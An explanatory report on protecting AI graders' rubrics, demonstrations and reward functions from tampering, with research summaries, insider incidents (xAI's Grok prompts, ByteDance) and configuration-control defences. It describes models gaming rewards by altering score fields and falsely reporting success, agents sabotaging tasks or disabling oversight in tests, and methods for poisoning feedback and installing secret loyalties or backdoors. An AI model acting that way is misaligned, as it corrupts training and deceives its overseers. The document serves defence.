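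Amazon Web Services (AWS) stores the address of a reward function, which its Bedrock service calls. The function runs on Lambda, which hosts small programs. According to AWS's *LambdaGraderConfig*, the address may end in a version number but doesn't have to. An address with no version runs the latest code, whereas the code of a published version can't change, as AWS's *Manage Lambda function versions* explains. AWS does not state in its description of this setting whether Bedrock looks up the address at every call. If it does, anyone who can edit an unversioned function can change the reward in the middle of a job. Until a customer has tested this with a harmless edit, it is safest to assume that such a change is possible.

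The standard could easily change by accident. Suppose a twenty-hour training job calls a function named "score-answer", and seven hours in, an engineer updates that function for another project. The first seven hours of training would follow one standard and the other thirteen another. Using an address that ends in version 4 would avoid this, but one that ends in a label such as "production" might not, because the label could be a Lambda alias, a name that AWS customers can point at a different version at any time.

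Calling a reward function and editing it require different permissions. AWS's *Access and security for Amazon Nova models* covers the permission that a training job needs to call the function, but not the permission to edit it. An audit that checks only the training job's role will show what the job can do, but not who can change its reward. The sample policy also uses wildcards for the region and account, which a careful owner would replace with specific values.

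The standard can change even when the reward function's version is fixed. According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*, a function can call external services or ask a language model to judge. If version 4 downloads its rubric from a shared document on each call, anyone who can edit the document can change the reward without changing the code. Teams that configure a judge through Bedrock's console may not realise that they have a function to protect, since the console creates one from their settings.

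SageMaker, another AWS service, also identifies the reward function by its Lambda address, but only for tasks with a single exchange. For longer interactions, customers run the reward function on their own infrastructure and must provide their own version control, according to AWS's *RFT evaluation*. CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records new Lambda versions, according to AWS's *Lambda Version Control*. AWS's *Running evaluations and interpreting results* recommends tracking reward function versions alongside model versions, but this recommendation doesn't prevent a job from running with an unversioned function.

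### Policies that travel with the message

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers receive their written policy with every message, so there is no stored copy to freeze. A company that runs the published weights on its own machines can't rely on OpenAI for version history or an access log.

The inventory has to list every application that calls the classifier. If three applications share one classifier, three teams can set its standard, and their copies of the policy may have come to differ without anyone intending it. If an application reads its policy from a settings page or a database, the inventory also has to list the people who can edit that page or database.

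### One user's votes

Companies that train models on user feedback give every user some influence over the standard. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much influence one user could have with only prompts and votes. Such a user can't write the model's answers, so an attacker has to get the model to produce a false answer.

The user asks the model to flip a coin and say that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle if it lands heads, or that no such species exists if it lands tails. The user then votes up the false answer and votes down the true one. The coin flip matters because a vote can reinforce only an answer that the model gives, and has little effect on one that it already gives nearly every time. The coin-flip prompt works on a strong model, GPT-5, which gave the false answer in 43% of trials, but the researchers ran the training experiments on Zephyr-7B-beta,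 a much smaller open model.

They trained it on 2,000 items of feedback, 10% of which came from the attack. They then asked it about wags without mentioning a coin. Before training, the model chose the false answer to multiple-choice questions 5% of the time. This rose to 51% after the basic attack and to 65% when the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to each prompt. General ability barely changed, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

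Mixing in ordinary feedback did not stop the attack. In a test with false financial news, training on 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. One person could cast that many poisoned votes in an afternoon. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attack survives because the poisoned votes all favor the same change, while the ordinary votes concern other matters and don't counteract it.

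The attack was weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With up to 5,000 items of feedback, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model still answered open questions about wags and the news as it had before. With 10,000 items, half of them poisoned, only 16% of its answers were false. But with the original 2,000 items, 10% of them poisoned, the model wrote code that skipped a security check in 60% of open-ended programming solutions. It seems easier to reinforce a bad habit that a model already has than to teach it a new fact. Training with direct preference optimisation instead also reduced the effect, to 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open ones.

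These were simulations, and a commercial service may filter votes in ways the researchers could not test. The votes also changed the model's weights, so they were not a runtime change. They still belong in the inventory because they served as the scores, and every user would then get the altered model. If a company also uses highly rated answers as demonstrations for its judge, a user's votes could influence the grader without any training.

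### Graders that change without an editor

Some judges revise their own instructions. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Learning While Evaluating, which was tested with GPT-4.1. The judge starts with general instructions. For each pair of answers, it writes more specific instructions, gives a verdict and then criticises its own reasoning. After every four cases, it uses these criticisms to revise the general instructions, without access to trusted labels at any point.

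On one benchmark of questions about images, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 74.5%, but on another it fell slightly, from 80.8% to 79.9%. A version that uses less compute updates the instructions only when the judge changes its verdict after the two answers swap places. It raised accuracy on both benchmarks, to 67.6% and 83.6%. With this version, 94.0% and 94.7% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap, up from 80.1% and 86.3%.

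A judge can be consistent and still wrong, and Jwa and colleagues acknowledge that the cheaper version can't detect cases in which the judge is wrong both times. An error in the instructions could therefore persist and even look like an improvement. The results also depend on the order of the cases, so the researchers averaged three random orders. Whoever supplies or sorts the cases has some influence as a result, including a trained model whose answers the judge is grading, though Jwa and colleagues did not test whether anyone could exploit it. As with DeepSeek-GRM's principles, an owner can't approve the instructions in advance.

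In other systems the grader's weights change during the run. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, train a reward model together with the model that it grades. For each step of a task, the reward model makes three separate evaluations, S₁ to S₃, each +1 for a good step or −1 for a bad one. The system adds their average to the final outcome O, which is +1 for success and −1 for failure:

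R = O + (S₁ + S₂ + S₃)/3

The trained model learns from the reward R, and each evaluation with score S receives a reward of R × S. Suppose two evaluations approve a step, one disapproves, and the task then fails. R is −1 for the failure plus 1/3 for the average score, or −2/3. Each approval therefore receives −2/3 and the disapproval receives +2/3, which trains the reward model to be more critical of such steps.

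This corrects disagreements but not shared mistakes. The system learns by comparing the three evaluations of a step, so if all three rate a bad step as good, they receive the same reward and nothing changes. The outcome also has to be trustworthy, because whoever controls the test for success or failure controls which way the reward model moves.

Joint training has real benefits, though they are modest in some settings. On computer-use tasks, it raised the reward model's accuracy in judging steps from 86.0% to 88.7%, and to 91.3% when another model also adjusted the difficulty of the tasks. The trained model's success rate was 48.3% with a fixed reward model, 49.6% with joint training, and 52.1% with joint training and difficulty adjustment. These gains give a developer some reason to accept a grader that changes during the run without anyone editing it.

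### When the trained model can choose its standard

The trained model itself holds a write path whenever its output affects which standard the grader applies. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, provide a formal account. They consider an agent that learns its reward function while also trying to maximise it. At the end of an episode, the history h of actions and observations gives each possible reward function R a probability P(R | h). The expected reward function for that history is

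e(h) = Σ P(R | h) × R, summed over every R

Before the episode ends, the average of e(h) depends on how likely each history is, which the agent's policy may affect. The learning process is riggable if, at some point in the episode, the agent can change this average through its choice of policy, and unriggable otherwise.

Uninfluenceable is a stronger condition. It requires that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over every μ

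where μ is a possible environment. The environment determines the reward function, and the agent's actions can only provide evidence about which environment it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as a goal. The mother will recommend banking, which earns a reward of 10, and the father will recommend medicine, which earns 1. The child earns more by asking the mother, even if asking her reduces the reward by 1.

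The same thing can happen to a grader that retrieves its demonstrations. Suppose a user asks for full instructions on keeping basil, and the assistant always writes the same short answer. Its only choice is whether to put the heading "Quick tip" at the top. The retrieval program searches for examples that resemble the whole conversation, including the answer. With the heading it finds demonstrations that favour brevity, and without it, demonstrations that favour thoroughness. Both standards deduct a point for the needless heading. The scores are invented:

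| Action | Score if brevity counts | Score if thoroughness counts | Standard retrieved | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the heading | 9 | 0 | Brevity | 9 |
| Leave it out | 10 | 1 | Thoroughness | 1 |

The heading makes the answer worse under both standards, yet it earns eight more points. In a batch with one answer of each kind, the average score is 5, so the answer with the heading has an advantage of +4 and the other has −4. The optimiser therefore makes the heading more likely. This can happen without the assistant understanding the retrieval program.

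Partial influence over which examples are retrieved can be enough to raise the expected reward. Suppose the heading only raises the chance of retrieving the brevity examples from 40% to 60%. Without the heading, the expected reward is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6. With it, the expected reward is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 0 = 5.4.

Searching with the user's question alone would remove the incentive. Both answers would then face the thoroughness standard, and the heading would earn 0 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues propose a similar but more general remedy, in which the agent pursues the reward function it would have learned by following some fixed policy. The agent's actual actions can't change what would have happened under that policy.

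They tested their ideas in a small simulated grid, where an agent could ask either parent and then collect money or a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent learned to ask neither and collect the money. It earned 4.9 by its own standard but −0.1 by the correct one. The equivalent for a grader would be an answer worded so that the retrieval program misses the examples that count against it.

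Even an unriggable process can go wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded for losing instead, which is much easier. White and black each still have a 50% chance of being the side whose win is rewarded, so the average hasn't changed, but the goal has been reversed. A dashboard that only counts how often each set of demonstrations is used might not show such a reversal.

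Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward for graders with runtime standards, since the reason to have such standards is that they are easy to modify. An owner can remove particular incentives, as in the basil example, but probably not all of them.

### Tampering and gaming

Security teams need to separate changes to the grader from answers that exploit it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. An agent may tamper with the reward function, by changing its code, its output or the feedback that updates it, or with the information the function receives about the world. In gaming, the reward process stays intact but gives a high score to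 behaviour that its designer didn't want.

An assistant is gaming the judge if it pads its text because the judge scores long answers higher. Planting a false test result for the judge to read is tampering with the judge's information. The "Quick tip" heading counts as tampering with the reward function if the owner intended only the user's question to select the demonstrations. Everitt and colleagues' definition depends on what the owner intended, so the owner has to write down which influences are legitimate before anyone can classify the rest.

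They illustrate the problem with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

(θ_diamond × number of diamonds) + (θ_rock × number of rocks)

where each θ is either +1 or −1. The settings start out wrong and reward rocks. A visit to the user corrects them, but the agent can also step on a tile and switch them itself. The best strategy for an ordinary reward-maximising agent is to set both to +1 and collect everything.

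One remedy is to have the agent judge its future plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function to give higher rewards later. However, this defence against tampering can also block legitimate edits. If the agent takes into account that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to protect the current one, and in the example it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it ignores that effect, it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. These results describe ideal agents under stated assumptions, including that the reward function affects nothing else in the world, and they don't predict how often real models will tamper.

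Experiments show that trained models can find such openings. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes work from 2026 in which researchers built four training tasks with deliberate loopholes but did not instruct the models to cheat. In one task, models submitted code to an automated evaluation as a structured file and learned to alter a score field in the system instead of solving the task. In another, models reported whether their own answers were correct, and when audits were rare they learned to claim success regardless. Fine-tuning a second model on a cheating model's outputs made the second model cheat more.

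The researchers' work shows why the inventory has to extend past the grader. A model that writes its own score leaves the rubric, the demonstrations and the grader's weights unchanged, so the owner could check all of them and find nothing wrong. The researchers put the loopholes there on purpose, so the work doesn't show how common they are in real training systems. IBM Research's account also gives no rates for the altered scores.

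## Assessing the risk from insiders

An insider can already change a grading standard through at least one of the write paths in the inventory, without having to break in as an outside attacker would. The owner therefore needs to know how much one person, one stolen account or one AI agent could change the standard alone. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses a definition from US government guidance, in which an insider has authorized access and does something harmful with it, on purpose or not.

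### What one account can do alone

At the imaginary gardening company, a colleague has to approve each change to the rubric, so one engineer can't change it alone. The twelve reviewers who correct the judge's scores face no such check. Suppose the dataset of corrections holds 57 sound entries and one reviewer adds three bad ones. The judge draws five entries at random for each call, and the chance that a draw contains none of the bad ones is

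(55 × 54 × 53) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.77

If the reviewer adds three bad examples, about 23% of calls include at least one of them, but only about one call in 3,400 includes all three. If the reviewer adds 57, which a determined person could write in a day or two, half the examples in a call are bad on average. Each of the five cloud engineers has far more power than the reviewer, because replacing the latest version of the reward function can affect every score at once.

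An owner can repeat this estimate for every account. The estimate depends on what change the account can make alone, what share of calls that change affects, and how many scores the grader would produce before somebody noticed. For example, a grader that scores 500 answers a minute produces 150,000 scores in five hours.

An assessment of insider risk should count accounts rather than people, because a thief who steals a reviewer's password gets the reviewer's permissions. Someone who controls two accounts may also be able to approve their own changes, which would let the engineer at the gardening company control the rubric alone.

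### The public cases

No public case has been proven to be an attack on a grader's standard. The closest cases involve a chatbot's instructions and other people's training jobs, and much of what is known about them comes from companies or individuals with a reason to defend themselves.

In February 2025, an xAI employee changed the system prompt of the company's chatbot Grok, the standing text that precedes every conversation. The change told Grok to ignore sources that accuse Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Users found the instruction because xAI left the prompt open to inspection, and the company removed it after they complained. Babuschkin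 said the system was working as it should. Openness did help users catch the change, but nothing had stopped one employee from making it for everyone.

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok's account on the social network X began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball salaries or the name of a streaming service. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that this went on for several hours. xAI blamed an unauthorized modification to the prompt and said whoever made it had bypassed the review process for code changes. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers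 around the clock.

xAI did not disclose who made the May change or what happened to that person. NDTV (2025) attributed it to a "rogue employee" and quoted Grok's own posts to that effect, but a chatbot's account of its maker's internal affairs is not evidence. A stolen account would also fit the little that xAI disclosed, although the promised checks suggest that the company had an employee in mind.

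xAI kept the first promise in part. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November 2025 that xAI was still regularly releasing the full text of its prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their frontier systems. But the published text did not always match the text in use. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI's explanation quoted a line from the system prompt that was missing from the published history, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended that it publish each prompt automatically on deployment. Outsiders can't check the other two promises in the same way. The July episode does show that another harmful prompt reached users two months after xAI made them, whether or not somebody had approved the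 line.

The ByteDance case is older and much more disputed. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024. According to TechNode, the company claims that the intern tampered with code in June and July to disrupt a research project's model training because he or she was unhappy with how the team shared its computing resources. Social media posts claimed up to $10 million in damage and 8,000 affected graphics processors. ByteDance called such figures "seriously exaggerated" and denied any effect on its commercial projects or large models (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*).

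ByteDance sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. A court awarded it 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and ordered him to forfeit his wages, according to a ruling seen by Bloomberg and relayed by iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was pending in October 2026, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

That month, the intern admitted using a program to stop or freeze another intern's jobs about five times over roughly ten days, but denied touching anyone else's work. Within a day, five former colleagues published a much more serious account under their own names. According to Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), they allege that the sabotage began in March, affected two projects and included code that pushed training in the wrong direction while the logs showed normal values. They also allege that he made the shuffling of data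 depend on the clock, so that nobody could replay a failed run and find the cause. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) adds that one project kept its processed training text on a server that the whole group shared, but warns that the colleagues' account is one side's statement and that he had not responded to it.

In a fourth case, a Beijing court sentenced an algorithm engineer to five years and ten months in prison. Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes it as the city's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. DoNews' *北京首例破坏AI模型案宣判*, a machine-written brief, reports that the engineer logged in without authorization and mistakenly deleted 89 terabytes of another department's training data. Given the length of the prison term, the claim that the deletion was a mistake needs a better source.

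| Case | Access used | Control bypassed | How people noticed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February 2025 | An employee's ability to push prompt changes | None known; the employee asked nobody | Users read the open prompt | Unknown; xAI reverted it after complaints |
| xAI, May 2025 | Ability to edit the prompt of Grok's account on X | Code review, by an undisclosed method | Users saw irrelevant replies | Several hours |
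| ByteDance, 2024 | An intern's access to the team's training systems | Unclear; ex-colleagues allege disguised faults and altered system files | Training runs failed; ex-colleagues say they caught him in the act on 30 July | Ten days (intern), June to July (ByteDance), nearly five months (ex-colleagues) |
| Beijing engineer, 2024 | Login to a server cluster | Authorization to use the cluster | Training system stopped working | Deletion on 3 September |

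Users caught both xAI changes because they could see the prompt or its effects. A grader's verdicts usually go straight to a training program, where outsiders don't see them, so an owner should not expect strangers to report a bad rubric within hours.

### Haste, grievance and malice

The February change shows a well-meaning employee in a hurry can do what an attacker would want. In the ByteDance case, the intern described his actions as a kind of vigilante justice against a colleague who was taking too much computing power. Pistillo and colleagues' definition covers both cases because it includes insiders who believe their actions are righteous or harmless.

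The choice of controls depends on the insider's motive. A mandatory approval step will usually stop someone in a hurry, while the threat of dismissal does little to deter a person who foresees no harm. An insider with a grievance may look for a way around the approval step and will probably try to hide the change.

Hasty changes are presumably more common than concealed ones, but concealed changes can last far longer. Suppose a company suffers four hasty changes a year, each lasting three hours, and one concealed change every ten years, lasting five months. The hasty changes would cause 12 hours of bad grading a year, while the concealed one would average about 360. The frequencies are invented and the five months is the ex-colleagues' disputed figure, but concealed changes would still cause more bad grading if they happened only once a century. An owner who plans only for honest mistakes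 because they are more frequent could miss the cause of most bad grading.

### Who might try

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes four kinds of attacker who might secretly alter an AI system. It focuses mainly on poisoned training data in the most advanced American models, so the last column below extends its list to a grader's runtime text.

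| Attacker | Banerjee and Aarne's assessment | Likely route to a grader's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Nation-state | Most likely; large budgets, limited by the risk of exposure | Recruited employee or stolen account |
| Insider | Moderately likely; legal penalties deter, but access makes success easier | Permissions already held |
| Misaligned AI agent | Models probably not capable enough yet, but may be soon | Agent's access to training code |
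| Terrorist organisation | Moderately likely to try, less likely to succeed | Public data that the grader retrieves |

Banerjee and Aarne leave out ordinary criminals because tampering pays less than theft or ransomware. That may not hold for every grader. If a grader ranks products or job applicants, a small change in its standard could be worth money to somebody.

The rankings are judgments that aren't based on incident counts. The argument about access is stronger. Most data for the later stages of training is private, so an attacker generally needs inside access to poison it. Banerjee and Aarne think that companies probably vet this data less strictly than text from the open internet. A judge's rubric and demonstrations are often private too.

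The gravest aim they consider is a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. This actor, which the paper calls the principal, could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model.

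A grader could in theory help to create such a loyalty. Suppose somebody edits the gardening company's rubric to give an extra half point to answers that recommend one brand of fertiliser. If 2% of prompts concern fertiliser, the average score over all prompts rises by at most 0.01, too little to notice on a dashboard. But when the model being trained writes two otherwise equal answers to a fertiliser question and only one recommends the brand, that one gets an advantage of +0.25 and the other gets −0.25. Over many such prompts, the model would learn to recommend the brand.

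The known demonstrations use fine-tuning. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained narrow loyalties into models of three sizes and asked auditors to find them from the models' behaviour. Auditors did better when they knew the principal, but detection remained low overall. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the ICML paper by its authors, cites a result more directly relevant to graders. Just 32 poisoned training examples, which one person could easily write, were enough to install a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) in a classifier that filters harmful content. The classifier lost so little of its general robustness that adversarial testers could have missed the change.

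### Why the rules have to cover executives

Banerjee and Aarne argue that senior leaders need particular scrutiny. An executive can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal review that is supposed to catch misuse. They cite Theranos, Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron as cases where concentrated power without accountability led to serious wrongdoing. None of these cases involved tampering with AI, so they support the general point about power more than any estimate of how often executives would alter a model. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* likewise recommends that developers check every request for access to the training pipeline, "including for executives".

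An executive who is not in the inventory may still be able to tell an engineer what to change. The owner should list this influence as a write path, because an engineer who fears for their job may not refuse.

Someone has to decide what a company's models reward, and its chief executive has a better claim to do so than a junior employee. Executives give up very little of that legitimate authority if they propose rubric changes under their own names, through the same process as everyone else. This openness helps prevent secret loyalties, because a loyalty is secret only if the people responsible for checking the model don't know about it.

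A tamper-evident log of changes to the prompts and training standards, open to an independent reviewer, can also protect an innocent executive. After the February incident, Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved at any point, and outsiders had only his word for it. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. Such a log would have given outsiders some way to test both accounts.

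### One document in place of a thousand raters

AI feedback gives an insider more influence because it replaces many separate judgments with one text. *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced a method in which a model compares answers according to a short list of written principles, doing much of the work that human raters used to do. The paper acknowledges that by reducing the need for human feedback, the method makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not thoroughly tested and observed.

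Suppose 1,000 human raters each label an equal share of the data, and an insider wants to flip a quarter of the labels. The insider needs 250 accomplices. If each has an independent 1% chance of reporting the scheme, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. With AI feedback, the insider can act alone by editing the principles the grader applies. *Secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on how attackers might install such loyalties, considers the corruption of human raters improbable, since many are anonymous and the attempt would probably leave a paper trail, but lists editing the governing document as a way to subvert AI feedback.

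Someone could also edit the written guidelines that human raters follow, but many raters would then read the new instruction, and some would probably ask about it. An AI judge applies the new text to the next pair of answers, with no raters there to question the change.

A single document is also easier to audit than a thousand people's private biases. Ten colleagues can read a two-page rubric over lunch and compare it with last week's version. An owner gets that benefit only if people who don't edit the rubric can read it and regularly do.

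### Advantages on the defender's side

The ICML paper calls secret loyalties "addressable" partly because a loyalty has to favour someone. Defenders can list plausible principals and test for each. For a grader, this means presenting the same pair of answers with different names and checking whether the verdict changes. Fifty names, twenty pairs of answers and two versions of each come to 2,000 comparisons, far fewer than the 30,000 in the steerability test. If the grader scores an answer higher when it praises the company's founder than when it praises a stranger in identical words, the difference needs to be explained.

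An insider also has to leave evidence behind. Lamerton and Roger found that monitoring the training dataset reliably identified their poisoned samples, even though the finished models mostly passed their audits. An insider who edits a rubric in ordinary English leaves a sentence that others can read. Banerjee and Aarne are less confident about detecting poisoned data, because in one published attack a language model failed to filter out the poisoned samples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

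Using several suppliers may help, since one insider is unlikely to control models at three companies. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy from more than one developer and have the models check each other's work. This protects a grader against a compromised model but not a compromised rubric. If three judges from three companies receive the same altered rubric, all three will probably follow it, and their agreement will make the result look more trustworthy. The owner would need to keep at least one judge's instructions where the people who can edit the first rubric can't change them.

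These advantages are weaker against plain sabotage, which may not favour anyone. Banerjee and Aarne expect sabotage to be relatively easy to detect through performance monitoring. According to the ByteDance ex-colleagues, people noticed that runs were failing, but for months they could not tell deliberate damage from ordinary faults. If their account is accurate, Banerjee and Aarne are too optimistic. Deliberate damage to a judge's grading would be similarly hard to identify if its verdicts were slightly random.

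### AI agents with write access

Developers increasingly use AI agents to write code, which can include graders and the simulated tasks used to train other models. Such an agent is an insider under Pistillo and colleagues' definition because it has authorized access and its actions can do harm. Many existing insider-risk programmes define an insider as a person, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, so these programmes may not check agents at all. Their memorandum concerns the US government's use of AI, but the same gap could appear in any company that vets its engineers and then lets an agent work under an engineer's account.

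In controlled tests, models have sabotaged tasks and tried to disable oversight. Pistillo and colleagues caution that these results do not establish how models will behave in ordinary use. Banerjee and Aarne are most concerned about an agent tampering with the training of its successor. An ordinary error could also do damage, much like the hasty change at xAI. An agent told to get a failing training environment running might loosen the test for success, and training would then reward the next model for unfinished work.

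Some of the usual protections against human insiders work less well against AI agents. Dismissal and prosecution don't deter a program. If an agent works under an engineer's account, the access log records its actions under the engineer's name. Two-person approval is much less useful when one copy of a model writes a grader and another copy approves it, because both copies may have the same flaw.

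Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding restrictions that limit the damage if both measures fail. For a grader's owner, the first step is to give every agent its own account and estimate what that account could do alone. If an agent can both write a grader and start the training job that uses it, the agent can decide what the training rewards without anyone's help, even if no one meant to give it that authority.

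## Deciding who may propose, approve and apply a change

After estimating what each account could do alone, an owner has to decide what each account should be able to do. Security engineers settle this for ordinary software and hardware through configuration control, in which nobody can change an important part of a system until someone else has reviewed and approved the change. Most of this process also works for graders. It works least well for demonstrations, which can change with every call.

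### Configuration control, step by step

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2019) sets out the process in *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (SP 800-128). The process begins with a list of configuration items, the parts of a system that people may change only through the process. At the imaginary gardening company, these would include the rubric, the demonstration pool, the reward function, the judge model's version and settings, and the program that selects demonstrations. Each item needs an approved baseline, a version that the responsible people have formally reviewed and agreed on.

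Suppose a support worker wants the judge to stop rewarding answers that open with a greeting. The request goes through nine steps:

1. The support worker requests the change. Anyone can do this, because a request alters nothing.
2. The company records the request.
3. Somebody decides whether the change needs control. The company may have exempted some kinds in advance, such as fixing a typing error in a comment that the judge never sees.
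4. An analyst works out how the change could affect security: what weaknesses it might introduce, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether it would weaken existing protections, and what safeguards would help.
5. The team tests the change.
6. A configuration control board approves or refuses it.
7. An authorized person applies it.
8. Somebody verifies that the live system matches what the board approved and works as expected.
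9. The company closes the request. The new version becomes the baseline, and the old one stays on file in case the company needs to restore it.

NIST accepts a board of as few as two members for a simple, low-impact system. Whatever the board's size, at least one authorized person independent of the requester should examine each change that isn't exempt. This is separation of duties, a rule that no one person can both make a change and approve it. People can advise the board without voting. For example, the supplier of the judge model might explain what a new version does differently, but shouldn't help decide whether to adopt it.

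Approval achieves little if people can bypass it. The gardening company's five cloud engineers can publish a new version of the reward function without review, and they still could under a policy that required them to ask first. The company would have to move that permission from the engineers to a release program that accepts only approved versions.

### What the US controls require

The agency's wider catalogue, SP 800-53, turns these ideas into numbered controls that an auditor can check. Under CM-3, an organisation decides which changes to control, reviews each proposal with explicit attention to security and privacy, records its decisions, and monitors the changes. Under CM-5, it defines and enforces physical and logical restrictions on who can make changes. According to the agency's commentary on CM-5, reproduced in STIGViewer's *Access Restrictions for Change*, only people who are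 both qualified and authorized may have access to start changes.

An engineer could approve their own rubric edit without breaking the wording of either control. CM-3 requires a decision on each change but doesn't require someone other than the proposer to make it. An optional addition, CM-5(4), requires dual authorization, meaning that two people must authorize a change before it takes effect. FedRAMP, the US government's assessment programme for cloud services, doesn't include dual authorization in any of its three baselines, according to its *Configuration Management (CM)*. It also leaves out CM-9(1), which assigns the design of the change process to people who don't develop the system. Only the most demanding baseline includes a mechanism that blocks changes until they are approved.

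A cloud supplier can therefore meet all of FedRAMP's configuration requirements even if one person controls a customer's rubric. An owner who wants better protection should ask for CM-5(4) by number and state that it covers rubrics, demonstrations and reward functions, because each organisation must specify what the control protects.

### A model from bookkeeping

Early work on computer security was mostly about keeping military secrets. In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, who worked for an accounting firm, argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* that businesses worry more about fraud and error than about secrecy. Their model comes from bookkeeping. A clerk changes a balance only by running a procedure that records a payment, debiting one account and crediting another so that the books still balance.

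In the Clark–Wilson model, the ledger is constrained data, which only certified procedures can change. To certify a procedure, somebody checks that it always takes valid data to another valid state. A separate integrity check confirms that the data are valid now, much as an auditor would. Anything that arrives from outside is unconstrained, and a certified procedure must either convert it into valid data or reject it. Permissions take the form

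(user, procedure, data)

so a clerk who may record payments in one ledger has no automatic right to record them in another. Every procedure also writes to a log that users can add to but not alter. Separation of duties applies to the permissions as well: whoever certifies a procedure can't run it, and only a certifier can change the list of who may.

| Part of the model | Rubric | Demonstration pool | Reward function |
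|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained data | Approved wording | Approved pairs, their labels and the selection program | Published code and any text it downloads |
| Unconstrained data | Staff suggestions | Users' conversations and reviewers' corrections | Files and answers that the code reads |
| Certified procedure | Tool that merges approved edits | Import program that checks source, format and label | Program that publishes approved versions |
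| Integrity check | Compare the text in use with the approved text | Compare checksums and rerun the reference set | Compare version and checksum |
| Separation of duties | The author of an edit can't approve it | The person who labels a pair can't admit it | The author of the release program can't use it on live training |

The gardening company's corrections feature fails this test. A reviewer's correction is unconstrained data, yet it can appear in the judge's prompt within two minutes, before anyone else has seen it. A queue would fix this. One reviewer would have permission to add a correction to the queue, and another to move it into the pool.

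Two people can still conspire, so Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the participants at random, which makes a conspiracy succeed only by chance. Suppose one of the eight engineers who can edit the rubric has an accomplice among the other seven. An engineer who can choose the approver can send every harmful edit to the accomplice. If the repository assigns the approver at random instead, the accomplice gets any given edit with probability 1/7, and all of three edits with probability 1/343, or about 0.3%. The engineer could get around this by withdrawing and resubmitting each edit until it went to the accomplice, so a resubmitted edit should go back to its first approver.

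### Where a grader differs from a ledger

Certifying a change to a grader is a statistical judgment, so it can be wrong even when everyone follows the procedure. A grading standard has no equation like the one in bookkeeping, where debits must equal credits and a mismatch shows that something is wrong. The closest thing to one is the reference set, which can show that 190 of 200 trusted verdicts still hold but can't guarantee anything about other cases.

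Demonstrations are also hard to approve because the judge may receive different ones on each call. A pool of 60 examples from which the judge draws five has 5,461,512 possible selections, or about 655 million if the order matters, which is too many for anyone to approve individually. The owner can instead approve the pool, the program that selects from it, and a limit on how many examples any contributor can supply. The steerability test provides a basis for that limit. If three flipped examples out of 16 can reverse a verdict, the selection program should never include more than two from the same account in one call. Two colluding accounts could still supply four, so the limit doesn't remove the need to check the examples.

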